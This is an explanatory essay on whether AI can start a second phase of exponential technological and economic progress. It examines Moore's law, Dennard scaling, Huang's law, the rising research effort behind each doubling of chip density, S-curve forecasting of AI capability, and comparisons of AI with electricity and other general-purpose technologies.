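# Can AI drive a second phase of exponential progress after the spread of computing?

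## What is the claim that AI starts a second phase of exponential progress?

For about half a century, cheaper and faster computer hardware was the main source of rapid technical progress. Each generation of chips did more calculation for the same money, and industries outside electronics, such as banking, air travel and medicine, reorganised themselves around computing. Computers are now almost everywhere, including phones, cars and offices, and fast networks connect them. Some technologists and economists think that artificial intelligence (AI), software that learns from data to do work that used to need human thought, can start a second period of similarly rapid progress.

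In its strongest form, the claim is that AI provides a new source of improvement that can drive a second phase of exponential progress. In the first phase, computing performance grew by a roughly constant percentage each year, so it kept doubling in the same length of time. That growth came mainly from better hardware, made possible by the regular shrinking of transistors known as Moore's law, which has since met physical limits. AI systems become more capable when developers train them with more computation, more data and better methods. Developers can do this with the chips, networks and data that already exist from the spread of computing, so they don't have to build that infrastructure first. And because AI is getting better at solving problems, it may help to improve AI itself.

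### The argument that one technology takes over from another

The claim follows a pattern that Kurzweil (2001) described before today's AI existed. In *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, he argued that any single method of solving a technical problem improves along an S-curve, slowly at first, then very fast, then slowly again as it nears its natural limit. In his account, when a method reaches its limit, inventors turn to a new one with its own S-curve, so overall progress stays exponential.

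Ray Kurzweil, an American inventor, found his best evidence in computing. He plotted the speed per thousand dollars of 49 twentieth-century calculators and computers and found that it rose continuously through five technologies: electromechanical calculators, relays, vacuum tubes, separate transistors and integrated circuits. Moore's law covers only the last of these. Kurzweil expected it to end by 2019 and three-dimensional circuits to take its place.

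Kurzweil also gave a simple model of why the rise should be exponential. Let V be computing power per dollar and W the accumulated knowledge of how to build computers. Suppose that V is proportional to W, and that people add to W at a rate proportional to the computing power they already have. Then W grows at a rate proportional to itself (dW/dt = kW), which is exponential growth, so V does too. If spending on computing also grows exponentially, k rises over time and growth becomes faster than exponential, with a shrinking doubling time. Kurzweil saw this in his data, where speed per dollar doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years between 1950 and 1966, and every year by the time he wrote.

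Kurzweil's argument depends heavily on the assumption that knowledge turns into better computers at a fixed rate, however much people already know. He calls this conservative, because separate innovations multiply one another's effects. But if each advance takes more work than the one before, the rate k shrinks, and the same equations give growth that slows down. The successor he had in mind was also another kind of chip, while the present claim applies his pattern to a new way of using chips.

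Suleyman (2026), who co-founded the AI company DeepMind and now develops AI at Microsoft, makes a recent version of the claim in *The Exponential Compute Ramp*. His evidence is the growth in training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. By his figures, it rose from 10¹⁴ operations in 2010 to over 10²⁶ for the largest models of 2025, a trillion-fold increase, or one doubling about every four and a half months. He calls this a new exponential, broader than Moore's law, because memory, connections between chips and software improved along with the chips themselves, and developers used many more chips. He expects another thousandfold increase by the end of 2028 and rejects the view that the curve must flatten.

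One of his comparisons supports the claim but overstates how far the gain exceeds Moore's law. Eight chips took 167 minutes to complete a standard training task in 2020, and eight newer ones took 5.5 minutes in 2023. That is a thirtyfold gain, and he says Moore's law would predict about threefold in three years. But the older chip was on sale in 2017 and the newer one dates from 2022, and over five years Moore's law predicts nearly sixfold. The gain is therefore about five times what Moore's law predicts, rather than ten times.

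There is a larger difference between the two men's measures. Kurzweil counted calculation per dollar. Suleyman counts total calculation per model, and a company can raise that simply by buying more chips, which he says companies have done. Spending cannot double every few months for long. Training compute is also an input. Suleyman thinks that better AI will follow from more of it, and so far he has had reason to, but a trillion-fold rise in operations is not a trillion-fold rise in ability. (Microsoft also sells computing, so he is hardly a disinterested witness.)

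### The objection that every exponential ends

Nothing in the physical world doubles for ever. Kurzweil himself mentions rabbits in Australia, which multiply until food and space run short. *AI industry's exponential faith throws a curve*, an Axios news analysis from October 2025, adds two cases from computing. The difficulty of removing heat at the atomic scale limited Moore's law, and the size of the human population limited Metcalfe's law, a rule about how networks gain value as they add users. On this view, AI will also level off unless it differs from every invention before it.

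Kurzweil replies that technology does not depend on a fixed stock of resources, because each generation of tools helps build the next. AI optimists make a more specific argument in which AI systems take over the work of improving AI. That could lead to self-sustaining acceleration, where progress speeds up even when outside inputs such as researchers and computing power stop growing.

The objection is correct as far as it goes. It leaves open how many doublings come first, as Axios concedes, and early data are very bad at settling that. Compare a quantity that starts at 10 and doubles every year with one that starts in almost the same way but has a ceiling of 1,000:

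| Year | Exponential | S-curve with a ceiling of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 |
| 1 | 20 | 20 |
| 3 | 80 | 75 |
| 5 | 320 | 244 |
| 7 | 1,280 | 564 |
| 10 | 10,240 | 912 |

At year three, ordinary measurement error would hide the difference between the exponential and the S-curve. By year ten, the exponential is eleven times higher. The S-curve's percentage growth rate at any moment equals its starting rate multiplied by (1 − x/L), where x is the current value and L is the ceiling. The S-curve therefore grows more slowly than the exponential from the first day, but the difference is too small to see while x is a small fraction of L.

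Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, looked for the turning point in data from METR, an organisation that tests AI systems. METR measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled human would need for the tasks that the model completes 50 per cent of the time. It had reported that this horizon had doubled every seven months since 2019. Ge and colleagues fitted an S-curve to the results of fifteen leading models and found that the turning point had already passed, in June 2025. They still thought exponential growth was plausible, but wanted to show how fragile the forecast was.

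Their own curve was fragile too. They minimised the error in task length itself, whereas METR had used logarithms, so the few newest models with the longest horizons almost entirely determined the fit. The next model released landed above the curve. *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, a May 2026 essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten ("sigmoid" is the mathematical name for an S-curve), puts this fit first in a list of plateaus predicted too early, followed by official forecasts that kept expecting solar power to level off. Its author suggests that people who know nothing about the causes of a trend should expect it to last about as long again as it already has. If the current run of AI progress is dated from 2019, this rule gives it seven more years on average and a 22 per cent chance of ending within two. A different starting date would give a different answer.

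In a thread on the forum LessWrong, *All exponentials are eventually s curves*, people debate whether to forecast with an exponential or an S-curve. One side wants anybody who draws an exponential to say what will run out. The other side replies that guessing a ceiling only adds a wrong number to a curve that was predicting well, much as a physicist working out where a baseball lands can ignore the weakening of gravity with height. The second argument is stronger for predicting next year's models. But a growth phase lasts decades, and a forecast that long depends mostly on what runs out.

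### How several S-curves can look like one exponential

Growth can continue after one technology stops improving. If each new technology raises performance tenfold and then stops improving, and a new one arrives every five years, performance doubles about every eighteen months on average for as long as replacements keep arriving. Over a long enough period, the separate steps look like one smooth exponential curve.

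In this account, continued exponential growth depends on new S-curves replacing those that flatten. Ge and colleagues prove what happens without replacements by multiplying together a fixed number of S-curves whose turning points come at regular intervals. The product grows exponentially while every component is still climbing. Growth then slows as the components flatten one after another, and it stops after the last turning point. They suggest that AI has recently had two such components, the basic language model and the "reasoning" that developers added from late 2024 by training models to work through a problem in steps. If so, AI would need a third component for exponential growth to continue.

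Sometimes no new technology takes over when the old one reaches its limit. According to Astral Codex Ten, the airspeed record rose through three or four kinds of engine, from propellers to ramjets, then stuck at about 3,500 kilometres an hour because nobody had enough reason to pay for the next kind. In Kurzweil's account, computing moved to a new technology four times. But he was looking back at a field where successors had appeared, and that history cannot guarantee another one.

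### Three claims that people run together

The idea of a second phase contains three claims, and any of them can be true while the others are false.

- AI capability grows exponentially. This concerns what the systems can do.
- AI use spreads quickly. This concerns how many people and firms use the systems, and for how much of their work.
- Economic output grows faster. This concerns the quantity of goods and services that people produce.

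Capability might double every few months at tasks that few employers need, or that they do not trust a machine to do, and output would hardly change. Output could also rise for years while capability stands still, because firms are learning to use the systems they have. The share of firms that use AI cannot exceed 100 per cent, so it must follow an S-curve even if everything else goes as the optimists hope.

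Economic output already grows exponentially, but slowly. It is usually measured by labour productivity, which is output per hour worked. Syverson, in *Understanding AI and Productivity*, puts US labour productivity growth at about 1.5 per cent a year in the 2010s, a rate at which productivity doubles in about 47 years. The economic claim is therefore that AI raises this rate. A chart of AI systems doubling their abilities within a year is not evidence that productivity will grow faster, though writers easily move from one claim to the other. Suleyman, for example, goes from operations per training run to "seismic gains in productivity" within a single essay.

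### A higher level or a faster rate

Even a real acceleration of the economy may be temporary. Economists distinguish a level effect, which raises output once, from a growth effect, which raises the rate of growth for as long as it lasts.

Suppose that AI makes the average worker 20 per cent more productive and that the gain takes ten years to spread through the economy. That is equivalent to an extra 1.84 per cent a year, compounded. If labour productivity would otherwise have grown by 1.5 per cent a year, it now grows by about 3.4 per cent, and for a decade the statistics look like the start of a new era. In the eleventh year growth falls back to 1.5 per cent. Workers are permanently 20 per cent more productive than they would have been, but AI no longer adds to growth. *Generative AI at the Crossroads* (Baily, Byrne and colleagues, 2025) gives the light bulb as an example, because productivity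 grew faster while people were installing it and the effect faded once everybody had one.

A smaller change that lasts can eventually raise output by more than the 20 per cent in the example above. Syverson reports that US labour productivity has grown by about 2.2 per cent a year since the middle of 2022. He does not know how much of this AI explains, and the pick-up began when AI investment was still small. If the higher rate held, output per person would be 7 per cent higher after ten years than at the old rate, 20 per cent higher after about 27 years, and 41 per cent higher after fifty, with the gap still growing. This is why the National Academies' *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Work* (2025) treats the growth rate of productivity as more important than its level in the long run.

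Some inventions keep growth up for longer than the light bulb did. Bresnahan and Trajtenberg (1992), in *General Purpose Technologies "Engines of Growth?"*, described the most important group, general-purpose technologies, which likely include the steam engine, the electric motor and the computer. People use these technologies widely, and the technologies keep improving and prompt further inventions in many industries. Each improvement makes research in those industries more productive, which produces further gains for a time. Baily, Kane and colleagues (2026) add a second group, inventions that make research itself more efficient by improving how people observe, analyse, communicate or organise. They find "suggestive evidence" that generative AI, which produces text, images and computer code, belongs to both groups. By Syverson's figures, past booms from general-purpose technologies added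 1 to 1.5 percentage points to annual productivity growth for a decade or two, so an AI boom on that scale could raise growth for a long time without raising it permanently.

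## Did computer hardware improve exponentially by itself?

Computer hardware did not improve exponentially by itself, although people who expect a second phase often talk as if it did. Computers have improved faster, and for longer, than any other general-purpose technology. They helped engineers design better computers, and sales of one generation of chips paid for the factories that made the next. But these feedbacks were too weak to sustain exponential improvement alone, so chip companies had to add researchers and money year after year. The kind of improvement also changed in the mid-2000s, when smaller transistors stopped making ordinary programs run much faster.

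### What Moore's law says

Moore's law is an observation about how many components engineers can fit on a chip. Gordon Moore published it in 1965, when he was director of research at the chip maker Fairchild Semiconductor. Putting more components on a chip makes each one cheaper, because they share the same piece of silicon and the same package. But if designers put in too many, more of the chips come out defective and the cost per component rises again. In 1965, the number of components per chip that gave the lowest cost per component was about 50. Moore saw that this number had roughly doubled every year, and he projected that it would reach 65,000 by 1975.

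The forecast held up well. In *Progress in Digital Integrated Electronics*, Moore (1975) attributed much of the growth to packing components more densely. The finest lines on a chip had shrunk from about 25 micrometres in 1961 to 5 micrometres, which by itself fits 25 times as many components into the same area. The rest came from larger chips and cleverer layouts. He expected growth to slow to a doubling every two years, or 41 per cent a year, which is what people now mean by Moore's law. The often-quoted figure of 18 months comes from his colleague David House and refers to chip performance.

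Mollick (2006) finds it odd that admirers called Moore's law "the only stable ruler" in a changing industry, since Moore had changed the predicted doubling time from one year to two within ten years. The two-year version lasted much longer.

### Why smaller transistors also made computers faster

More transistors do not automatically make a computer faster, but for about thirty years they did, because of Dennard scaling, a relationship that Robert Dennard and his colleagues at IBM described in 1974.

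Suppose engineers shrink every dimension of a transistor by 30 per cent, the usual step from one generation of chips to the next. Each transistor takes up about half the area (0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49), so twice as many fit on the chip. The power a transistor uses is proportional to C × V² × f, where C is its capacitance (the charge it holds per volt), V is the voltage and f is how often it switches. In the smaller transistor, C and V both fall to 0.7 of their old values, and f can rise by a factor of 1/0.7, or about 1.43. The power per transistor is therefore 0.7 × 0.49 × 1.43, or about half of what it was. Because power and area per transistor both halve, the chip runs no hotter than before, although it has twice as many transistors and each switches about 40 per cent faster.

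Clock speed, the number of steps a processor takes per second, rose from about 5 million in IBM's 1981 personal computer to about 2 billion in 2000. Soon afterwards it levelled off at around 3.5 billion. Very small transistors leak current even when switched off, and the leak gets worse as the voltage falls, so engineers could no longer keep lowering the voltage. Any further rise in clock speed would have produced more heat than a chip can get rid of.

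The shrinking itself lasted about ten years longer. *Measuring Moore's Law* (Flamm, 2018) reports that new chip generations stopped arriving every two years in 2014. By then Intel, which had kept to that schedule most closely, was taking nearly four years to produce its next generation.

### What replaced faster clocks

Chip makers first turned to chips with several processors, called cores. Two cores can do twice as much work as one if the work divides into separate parts, but often it doesn't. If a tenth of a program has to run one step after another, 16 cores make it 6.4 times faster, 64 cores make it 8.8 times faster, and no number of cores can make it more than ten times faster. This limit matters less when programs apply the same operation to many pieces of data at once, as in graphics and AI training.

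*Twenty-first century progress in computing* (Coyle and Hampton, 2023) links standard tests together to cover the years from 1998. Processors' speed at finishing a single task improved more slowly after about 2005. The number of tasks they could finish in a given time kept rising at the old pace for another ten years, because extra cores count fully on that measure, and then its growth slowed too.

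Companies also moved some work to specialised chips. A general-purpose processor must handle every kind of calculation, so its designers have to compromise. The designers of a specialised chip can arrange the flow of data for one kind of problem and fill the chip with many small units that calculate at the same time. The best-known example is the graphics processing unit (GPU). Nvidia and others built GPUs to draw video games, and they turned out to suit the calculations in machine learning.

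Specialised chips had always been possible. *The Decline of Computers as a General Purpose Technology* (Thompson and Spanuth, 2018) explains why few companies bothered with them while general-purpose chips were improving fast. By US official statistics, chip performance per dollar rose by 48 per cent a year between 2000 and 2004, but by less than 10 per cent a year from 2008. If a specialised chip does ten times as much per dollar as a general-purpose one, general-purpose chips improving by 48 per cent a year catch up in six years. At 10 per cent a year they take 24, which leaves plenty of time to earn back the cost of the design.

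The remaining option was to connect more chips together. BOND's *Trends in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a slide deck from an investment firm, reports that the performance of leading AI supercomputers grew about 2.5-fold a year between 2019 and 2025. Each year's machines had 1.6 times as many chips as the previous year's, and each chip did 1.6 times as much. Buying more chips therefore accounted for half of the growth in percentage terms.

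### The growing effort behind each doubling

Even while Moore's law held, each doubling of chip density took more work than the one before. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) estimates that a doubling had come to need more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s.

Bloom and colleagues started from an identity: the growth rate of a technology equals research productivity multiplied by the number of researchers. If a team of fixed size could keep improving chips by the same percentage every year, research productivity would be constant. They took the growth rate from Moore's law, as a steady 35 per cent a year (a two-year doubling, compounded continuously). The number of researchers was harder to measure. In the 2017 working version of the paper, they added up the research spending of 30 chip makers and 11 makers of chip-making equipment,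 and divided it by the average income of male graduates. Because the spending covers laboratory equipment and computers as well as salaries, the result is the number of skilled people the money could have hired, not a headcount.

This measure of research effort rose 18-fold between 1971 and 2014, while the growth rate stayed the same. Research productivity must therefore have fallen 18-fold, a decline of 6.8 per cent a year, or a halving about every ten years. At the research productivity of 2014, an industry with the research effort of 1971 would have needed about 36 years for one doubling.

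The 18-fold figure is less certain than it sounds, because large companies do research on many things besides processors. When Bloom and colleagues counted only the share of each firm's spending that matched its share of semiconductor patents, effort rose eightfold. A broader count gave 26-fold. Intel alone gives 347-fold, but it was a new company in 1971, with 0.4 per cent of the industry's research, so that figure mostly reflects Intel's own growth. Missing firms that were active in the 1970s and later disappeared would make the rise look too steep, so they included companies such as Fairchild. Ideas borrowed from other fields cannot explain the result, since such ideas would make chip researchers look more productive over time. Even the eightfold figure seems enough to support the direction of the finding.

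Equitable Growth's *Must-Read*, a blog post on the working paper, questions the word "harder". A doubling in 2014 added far more transistors than a doubling in 1971, so it is unsurprising that it took more people. Measured by transistors added, researchers had become much more productive. Doubling every two years for 43 years multiplies density about three million times, so each unit of research effort was adding roughly 165,000 times as many transistors. Both descriptions are correct, but exponential growth means growth by a constant percentage, so the percentage gained per researcher is the right measure for it. Bloom and colleagues concede that "Is exponential growth getting harder to achieve?" would have been a more accurate title.

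Factories became more expensive too. An industry rule of thumb, sometimes called Moore's second law, is that the cost of a chip factory doubles about every four years. Thompson and Spanuth put the cost at $7 billion in 2017, plus roughly the same amount to design a new generation of chips and bring it into production. Only three of the 25 companies that made the most advanced chips around 2000 were still paying to keep up by 2018.

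For a long time manufacturers could still hold down the cost of each transistor despite this. That cost is the cost of processing each unit of silicon area multiplied by the area each transistor takes up. Each new generation halved, or nearly halved, the transistor's area but made processing more expensive. Every so often the industry moved to larger wafers, the discs of silicon on which it makes many chips at once, and this brought the processing cost per unit area back down. Flamm explains that smaller transistors and larger wafers together cut the cost of a transistor by 20 to 30 per cent a year. The last move to a larger wafer came around 2002. Manufacturers had planned another for about 2012, but it had still not happened when he wrote.

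### Why the feedbacks were not enough

Computers did help to make better computers. Chip engineers use them to simulate circuits, materials and optical equipment, so, in Flamm's account, cheaper computing made it cheaper to develop the next generation of chips. (Using AI to design chips is a recent extension of the same feedback.)

Thompson and Spanuth describe a second feedback loop, driven by sales. The first computers were so expensive that only a few buyers, such as the armed forces and space programmes, could afford them. Those purchases funded better and cheaper chips, which attracted more industries, and their spending funded the next improvement. Sales of personal computers were still growing by 9 per cent a year between 2000 and 2010, and Intel spent $183 billion on research and factories in about a decade.

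The industry needed 18 times as much research effort in 2014 as in 1971 to achieve the same percentage gain, even though computers had given engineers far better design tools. The problems grew harder faster than the tools improved. Computers could simulate a new transistor, but people still had to think of it, find materials for it and work out how to manufacture it by the billion.

The pace of improvement also depended partly on coordination across the industry. A new generation of chips needed new optics, materials, machines and design software, all ready at the same time and mostly from different companies. In the early 1990s SEMATECH, an American research consortium, sponsored a shared timetable meant to speed up development, and the timetable later became international. Flamm credits it with shortening the gap between generations from three years to two.

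The sales feedback worked differently, by producing money that companies used to hire more people and build more factories. It needed a market that kept growing. Thompson and Spanuth point out that it can also run backwards: if chips improve more slowly, customers replace them less often, which leaves less money for the next improvement. Soft Machines' *Eroom’s law strikes again*, a blog post on research productivity, attributes much of the slowdown in computing power to the unsustainable rise in research effort. That is plausible for the years after 2014, but it explains less about the mid-2000s, when the obstacle was heat.

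### Jumping to new technologies, or splitting into two lanes

Some computer scientists share Kurzweil's view that jumps to new technologies can keep exponential growth going for decades, but only if growth continues at three levels at once. Chips, complete computer systems and the number of people who use them must all keep growing, since a bottleneck at any level holds up the others. Their best evidence is that earlier jumps kept growth going. When clock speeds stalled, chip makers moved to several cores, and when programs proved hard to divide, programmers divided the data. The number of calculations a computer could do with one kilowatt-hour of electricity doubled about every 1.6 years from 1946 to 2009, through several changes of technology.

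Thompson and Spanuth accept that some computing will keep improving quickly, but worry that the gains no longer reach everybody. While everyone used much the same processors, an improvement paid for by the games industry or banks also helped a small laboratory with an unusual program. Once the largest users move to specialised chips, they stop paying for progress in general-purpose ones. Computing then splits into a fast lane for work that justifies its own chips and a slow lane for everything else.

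They compare this with the electric motor. Around 1917 a sewing machine with a built-in motor cost $35, more than a quarter of an average household's monthly income, so the Hamilton-Beach company sold a universal home motor for $11.50 that could drive several appliances. But motors never improved fast enough for one design to suit both a small fan and a blender, so manufacturers went back to building a different motor for each. Computers could keep using general-purpose chips for decades only because those chips improved so quickly.

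### Testing Huang's law

In 2018 Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, said that the company's GPUs had become 25 times faster in five years, which is a doubling about every 13 months. He said he would have expected a tenfold gain from Moore's law, although doubling every two years gives less than sixfold. Journalists later named the GPU trend Huang's law. Huang credited the whole system, including the chips, the connections between them and the software.

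Two sets of measurements track what buyers of computer hardware got for their money. Coyle and Hampton cover general-purpose processors and GPUs up to 2022. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, covers AI chips sold between 2023 and 2025 and weights each chip by how much buyers spent on it.

| Chips | Period | Yearly rise in performance per dollar | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
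| General-purpose processors | 2000–2005 | 57% | 1.5 years |
| General-purpose processors | 2005–2015 | 23% | 3.4 years |
| General-purpose processors | 2015–2022 | 3% | 21 years |
| GPUs | 2006–2015 | 39% | 2.1 years |
| GPUs | 2015–2022 | 21% | 3.7 years |
| AI chips | 2023–2025 | 49% | 1.7 years |
| Huang's law, if it applied per dollar | | 90% | 1.1 years |

Hardware did not improve nearly as fast as Huang's law claims in any period. The figures support Thompson and Spanuth, since AI chips now improve about as fast as ordinary processors did around 2000, while ordinary processors have nearly stopped improving. The 3 per cent figure somewhat exaggerates the contrast because it averages four tests, including one on which performance per dollar fell. On the two tests where extra cores help, it rose by 10 to 13 per cent a year. Companies can also rent specialised chips through cloud services,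 so the slowdown mostly affects programs that cannot run on such chips.

The 49 per cent figure is also uncertain, and the true rate could be anywhere from 36 to 66 per cent. Epoch AI found almost no improvement until the middle of 2024, then a jump when buyers switched to Nvidia's Blackwell generation, so the three years of data contain essentially one jump. The measure uses peak performance from the specification sheet, which real programs rarely reach. Newer chips can work with shorter, less precise numbers, which often exaggerates improvement, so Epoch AI gives less credit for operations on shorter numbers.

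Huang's law fits the data much better if it refers to the performance of a single chip, which is closer to what Huang said. Nvidia's GB300, on sale from 2025, has about 200 times the performance of its P100 from 2016. A doubling every 13 months would have given about 320 times. But the GB300 costs about 5.5 times as much after inflation, so a dollar buys about 37 times as much computing. That is still more than the 23 times that Moore's law predicts over nine years.

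The result per watt is similar. Nvidia rates the P100 at 250 to 300 watts, depending on the version, and the GB300 at up to 1,400. Performance per watt therefore rose about 36 to 43 times, or roughly 50 per cent a year, close to the long-run trend before 2009. Data from 2026 also suggest that efficiency has improved. The largest data centre in Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* has the computing power of 1.5 million Nvidia H100 chips, which date from 2022, and the largest sites draw close to a gigawatt. That is about 670 watts for each H100's worth of computing, including cooling, whereas an H100 alone uses up to 700 watts.

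Peak performance may understate what users gain. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, the capacity to run AI agents, which carry out long tasks in many steps, grew 4.6-fold in a year, while raw computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. This fits Huang's point that the whole system matters, though one year is too short to establish a law.

Most of the recent growth in AI computing power has come from higher spending. Buyers paid about $3.8 billion for the chips in Epoch AI's data in the first quarter of 2023 and about $60 billion in the last quarter of 2025, in constant dollars. Spending therefore rose about 16-fold while performance per dollar rose about 2.5-fold, so the computing power bought each quarter rose about fortyfold. Quarterly sales of computing power grew fastest in 2023, at a rate of about sixfold a year, and have grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If chips keep improving by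 49 per cent a year, even that slower growth requires spending to rise by about two-thirds every year.

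## Is AI a new technological wave or a later stage of the computer revolution?

It is reasonable to see AI either as the latest product of the computer revolution, because it runs on computers, or as a new general-purpose technology that needs an old one, as railways needed steam engines. The evidence slightly favours the second view, mainly because AI keeps improving and researchers have started to use it in their own work. People who see a late stage tend to expect the gains to fade once everybody has adopted AI, while people who see a new wave expect each round of gains to lead to another.

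### Perez's case for one long revolution

In *Technological Revolutions and Financial Capital* (2002), the economist Carlota Perez describes five waves of technological change, each lasting roughly half a century. The first began with mechanised cotton mills in 1771, and steam railways followed in 1829, steel and electricity in 1875, and cars and mass production in 1908. The fifth, in information and communications, began in 1971, when Intel launched the microprocessor, a complete processor on a single chip.

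In Perez's account, each revolution has two main phases. During installation, investors put money into the new technology, often far more than it can earn at the time, and companies build its infrastructure. This phase usually ends in a financial crash. Deployment begins after a difficult period of adjustment, when the technology spreads through the whole economy and most people finally benefit. Eventually markets fill up, improvement slows, and investors look for something new.

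The telecommunications boom of the late 1990s was a typical installation phase. Baily and colleagues cite an estimate that in late 2002 only 10 per cent of long-distance optical fibres in Europe and North America carried any signal, and that those fibres used only 10 per cent of their wavelengths. Companies were using about 1 per cent of the capacity they had built. Creditors were soon trying to sell the idle networks for a tiny fraction of their cost.

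Perez places AI within the computer revolution. AI depends on the internet, which supplies much of its training data and connects it to users, and the internet depends on microprocessors. In her scheme, each revolution also has its own cheap input, such as oil in the age of the car, and the input for AI is still the chip.

AI's dependence on older technology doesn't settle whether it is a new wave. Perez counts computing as a separate revolution even though microprocessors depend on electricity. Baily and colleagues reproduce a list of general-purpose technologies that counts the steam engine separately from the railway, and the computer separately from the internet. AI could have its own entry too, even though it needs computers and the internet.

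The point about cheap inputs is stronger, but it depends on what counts as the input. If the input is calculation, AI continues a fall in price that began decades ago, but the ability to write, translate or program became cheap only recently.

The present boom in data centres also resembles a new installation phase, since companies are building capacity for demand they expect but do not yet have. Perez could reply that a single revolution may have more than one bubble, which is how she has described the crashes of 2000 and 2008. But in that case, another investment boom is little help in judging whether a new revolution has started.

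### Light bulb, dynamo or microscope

Baily and colleagues look at what generative AI does rather than where it came from, and compare it with three older inventions. The light bulb represents inventions that raise productivity once. The dynamo, which turns motion into electric current, represents general-purpose technologies, and the compound microscope represents inventions that make research more efficient.

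They explain that a general-purpose technology such as the dynamo raises growth for longer than a single invention such as the light bulb because it leads to further inventions. If one invention raises productivity by 5 per cent and takes ten years to spread, it adds about half a percentage point to annual growth during those ten years and nothing afterwards. If the dynamo leads to another invention of that size every five years, two are always spreading, and they add about one point a year for as long as new ones keep coming. Better research tools might cut the wait to four years, which would raise the addition to about 1.2 points. Slow adoption would delay these gains without changing the eventual growth rate, because more inventions would be spreading at the same time.

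Generative AI passes the test of continual improvement most easily. Baily and colleagues count only getting more output from the same inputs as a productivity gain, which excludes a model that does better only because its developer spent more on it. They report that better methods halved the cost of training a model of a given size about every eight months through 2024. GPUs also kept doing more calculation per dollar.

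The evidence that AI prompts further inventions is weaker. Baily and colleagues point to coding assistants, robots that take instructions from AI models, and software that generates thousands of product designs from a specification. But some of the examples they use to illustrate generative AI date from before it was practical. JPMorgan Chase's contract-review program, which the bank said saved 360,000 hours of work, was in use in 2017. Cases like this make it hard to distinguish a new wave from the steady progress of earlier software.

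Wide use was the hardest test to pass when they wrote in September 2025, because few firms outside the large corporations had adopted AI.

### How good is the evidence for the microscope?

Baily and colleagues think the case for generative AI as a research tool is strong. It can fill in missing parts of a telescope image, find patterns of opinion in huge collections of text, draft grant applications, and simulate some experiments that would otherwise need a laboratory. They also looked for signs that researchers use it. Life, physical and social scientists make up 0.9 per cent of US employment, but accounted for 6.4 per cent of requests to Claude, Anthropic's AI model. From 2023, about 60 listed companies each quarter mentioned AI in connection with research when they presented their results to investors.

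These figures show that scientists use AI, but not that it helps them discover more. The scientific discovery tasks that Baily and colleagues picked out made up only 0.9 per cent of all requests to Claude, so the scientists mostly asked for help with other things.

The patent evidence from Baily and colleagues has a timing problem. The number of AI-related US patents rose by half from 2018 and levelled off in 2019. They connect this to the transformer, the design behind most current language models, which Google researchers published in 2017. But the patent office usually takes about two years to grant a patent, so inventors had probably applied for many of these before they could have used the transformer.

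Early versions of the paper cited stronger evidence, a study claiming that AI greatly sped up the discovery of new materials. The student author's university later questioned the work, and Baily and colleagues stopped relying on it. They now say credible measurements of AI's effect on research are still needed.

In an early 2025 evaluation of The AI Scientist, a program from Sakana AI that tries to carry out whole research projects, coding errors ruined five of its twelve experiments. AI programs have improved a great deal since then, so the result is a poor guide to what they can do now.

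Another of their doubts is whether AI models learn underlying laws or only rules of thumb. Researchers trained a model on moves from the board game Othello without giving it the rules, and it learned to play sensibly even in situations that were not in its training data. The researchers concluded that it had formed an internal model of the game, but others think it had learned a large collection of rules of thumb. In science, rules of thumb may be enough to predict how a new alloy will behave, but they won't provide the law that explains its behavior.

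Baily and colleagues' forecast is more modest than their classification suggests. They expect AI to make a noteworthy contribution to the level of labour productivity, with a wide range of possible outcomes. They also warn that the boost from earlier machine learning may be fading. If so, generative AI would have to match the gains machine learning brought to companies such as Amazon and Facebook just to keep productivity growth where it was.

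### Why the dynamo took so long to pay off

In 1987 the economist Robert Solow said that people could see the computer age everywhere except in the productivity statistics. David (1990), an economic historian, replied that people in 1900 could have said the same about dynamos. Productivity growth was slow between 1890 and 1913, although electric power was spreading.

David's explanation is about how factories used power. A steam-powered factory had one big engine that turned a long shaft, usually under the ceiling, and belts carried the motion down to each machine. The machines had to stand where the belts could reach them, and the shaft kept turning even if only one machine was in use. Many of the first factories to buy an electric motor used it to turn the same shaft, which saved some energy but changed little else.

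The large gains from electric power came when managers gave every machine its own motor. They could then arrange the machines in the order of the work, put up lighter buildings and stop one machine without stopping the others. According to *Artificial Intelligence and the Modern Productivity Paradox* (Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson, 2019), this approach took up to thirty years to become common. At least half of US factories had no electric power until 1919.

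In *General Purpose Technologies* (2005), Jovanovic and Rousseau tested David's comparison with more data. They dated each era from the year the technology reached 1 per cent of the typical industry, which was 1894 for electricity and 1971 for computing. In both eras, productivity grew more slowly than in the decades just before. The price of computing fell at least 100 times faster than the price of electricity had, and patents rose more steeply. But electricity reached nearly every industry at about the same time, whereas some industries hardly used computers until after 1985.

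Jovanovic and Rousseau concluded that the full effect of computing was still to come. They had earlier predicted that growth in the first half of this century would be higher than in the 1950s and 1960s. Just past the midpoint of that period, growth has so far fallen short of their forecast.

Factories may also have benefited from electricity sooner after adopting it than is usually thought. *Powering Up productivity* compares US industries and counties between 1890 and 1940. Industries that already used a lot of energy had the most to gain from electricity, and those near early hydroelectric plants could get it first. Productivity in these industries rose quickly and stayed higher, and reorganisation soon followed. This suggests that national productivity rose slowly because many factories could not yet get cheap power or had little use for it, rather than because adopters needed decades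 to learn how to use it. AI is available to anyone with an internet connection, so its productivity gains could arrive sooner than David's comparison implies.

### Had computers already done their work by 2013?

When economists again compared computers with electricity in the early 2010s, computers had already produced one productivity boom. Brynjolfsson and colleagues report that US labour productivity grew by 2.8 per cent a year from 1995 to 2004 but by only 1.3 per cent a year from 2005 to 2016.

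Robert Gordon, an economist at Northwestern University, thinks that the boom was a one-off and that computing had largely run its course. His reasons come from comparing it with what came before. In *Comments on Daniel Sichel’s Review Article (2016)*, he argues that the great inventions of the late nineteenth century, above all electricity and the internal combustion engine, completely changed how people worked, both in business and at home. Since 1970, he says, total factor productivity has grown about a third as fast as it did between 1920 and 1970. (Total factor productivity is the part of output that the amounts of labour and capital do not explain, so economists often use it as a rough measure of technical progress.)

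A 2013 issue of *International Productivity Monitor* printed Gordon's argument, a more hopeful paper, and a comment on that paper. The hopeful paper, *Is the Information Technology Revolution Over?* by Byrne, Oliner and Sichel (2013), divided the growth of labour productivity into the parts due to more capital per hour worked, a more skilled workforce, and greater efficiency. It then added up the contributions of information technology, including both the computers that businesses used and the efficiency gains of the companies that made them.

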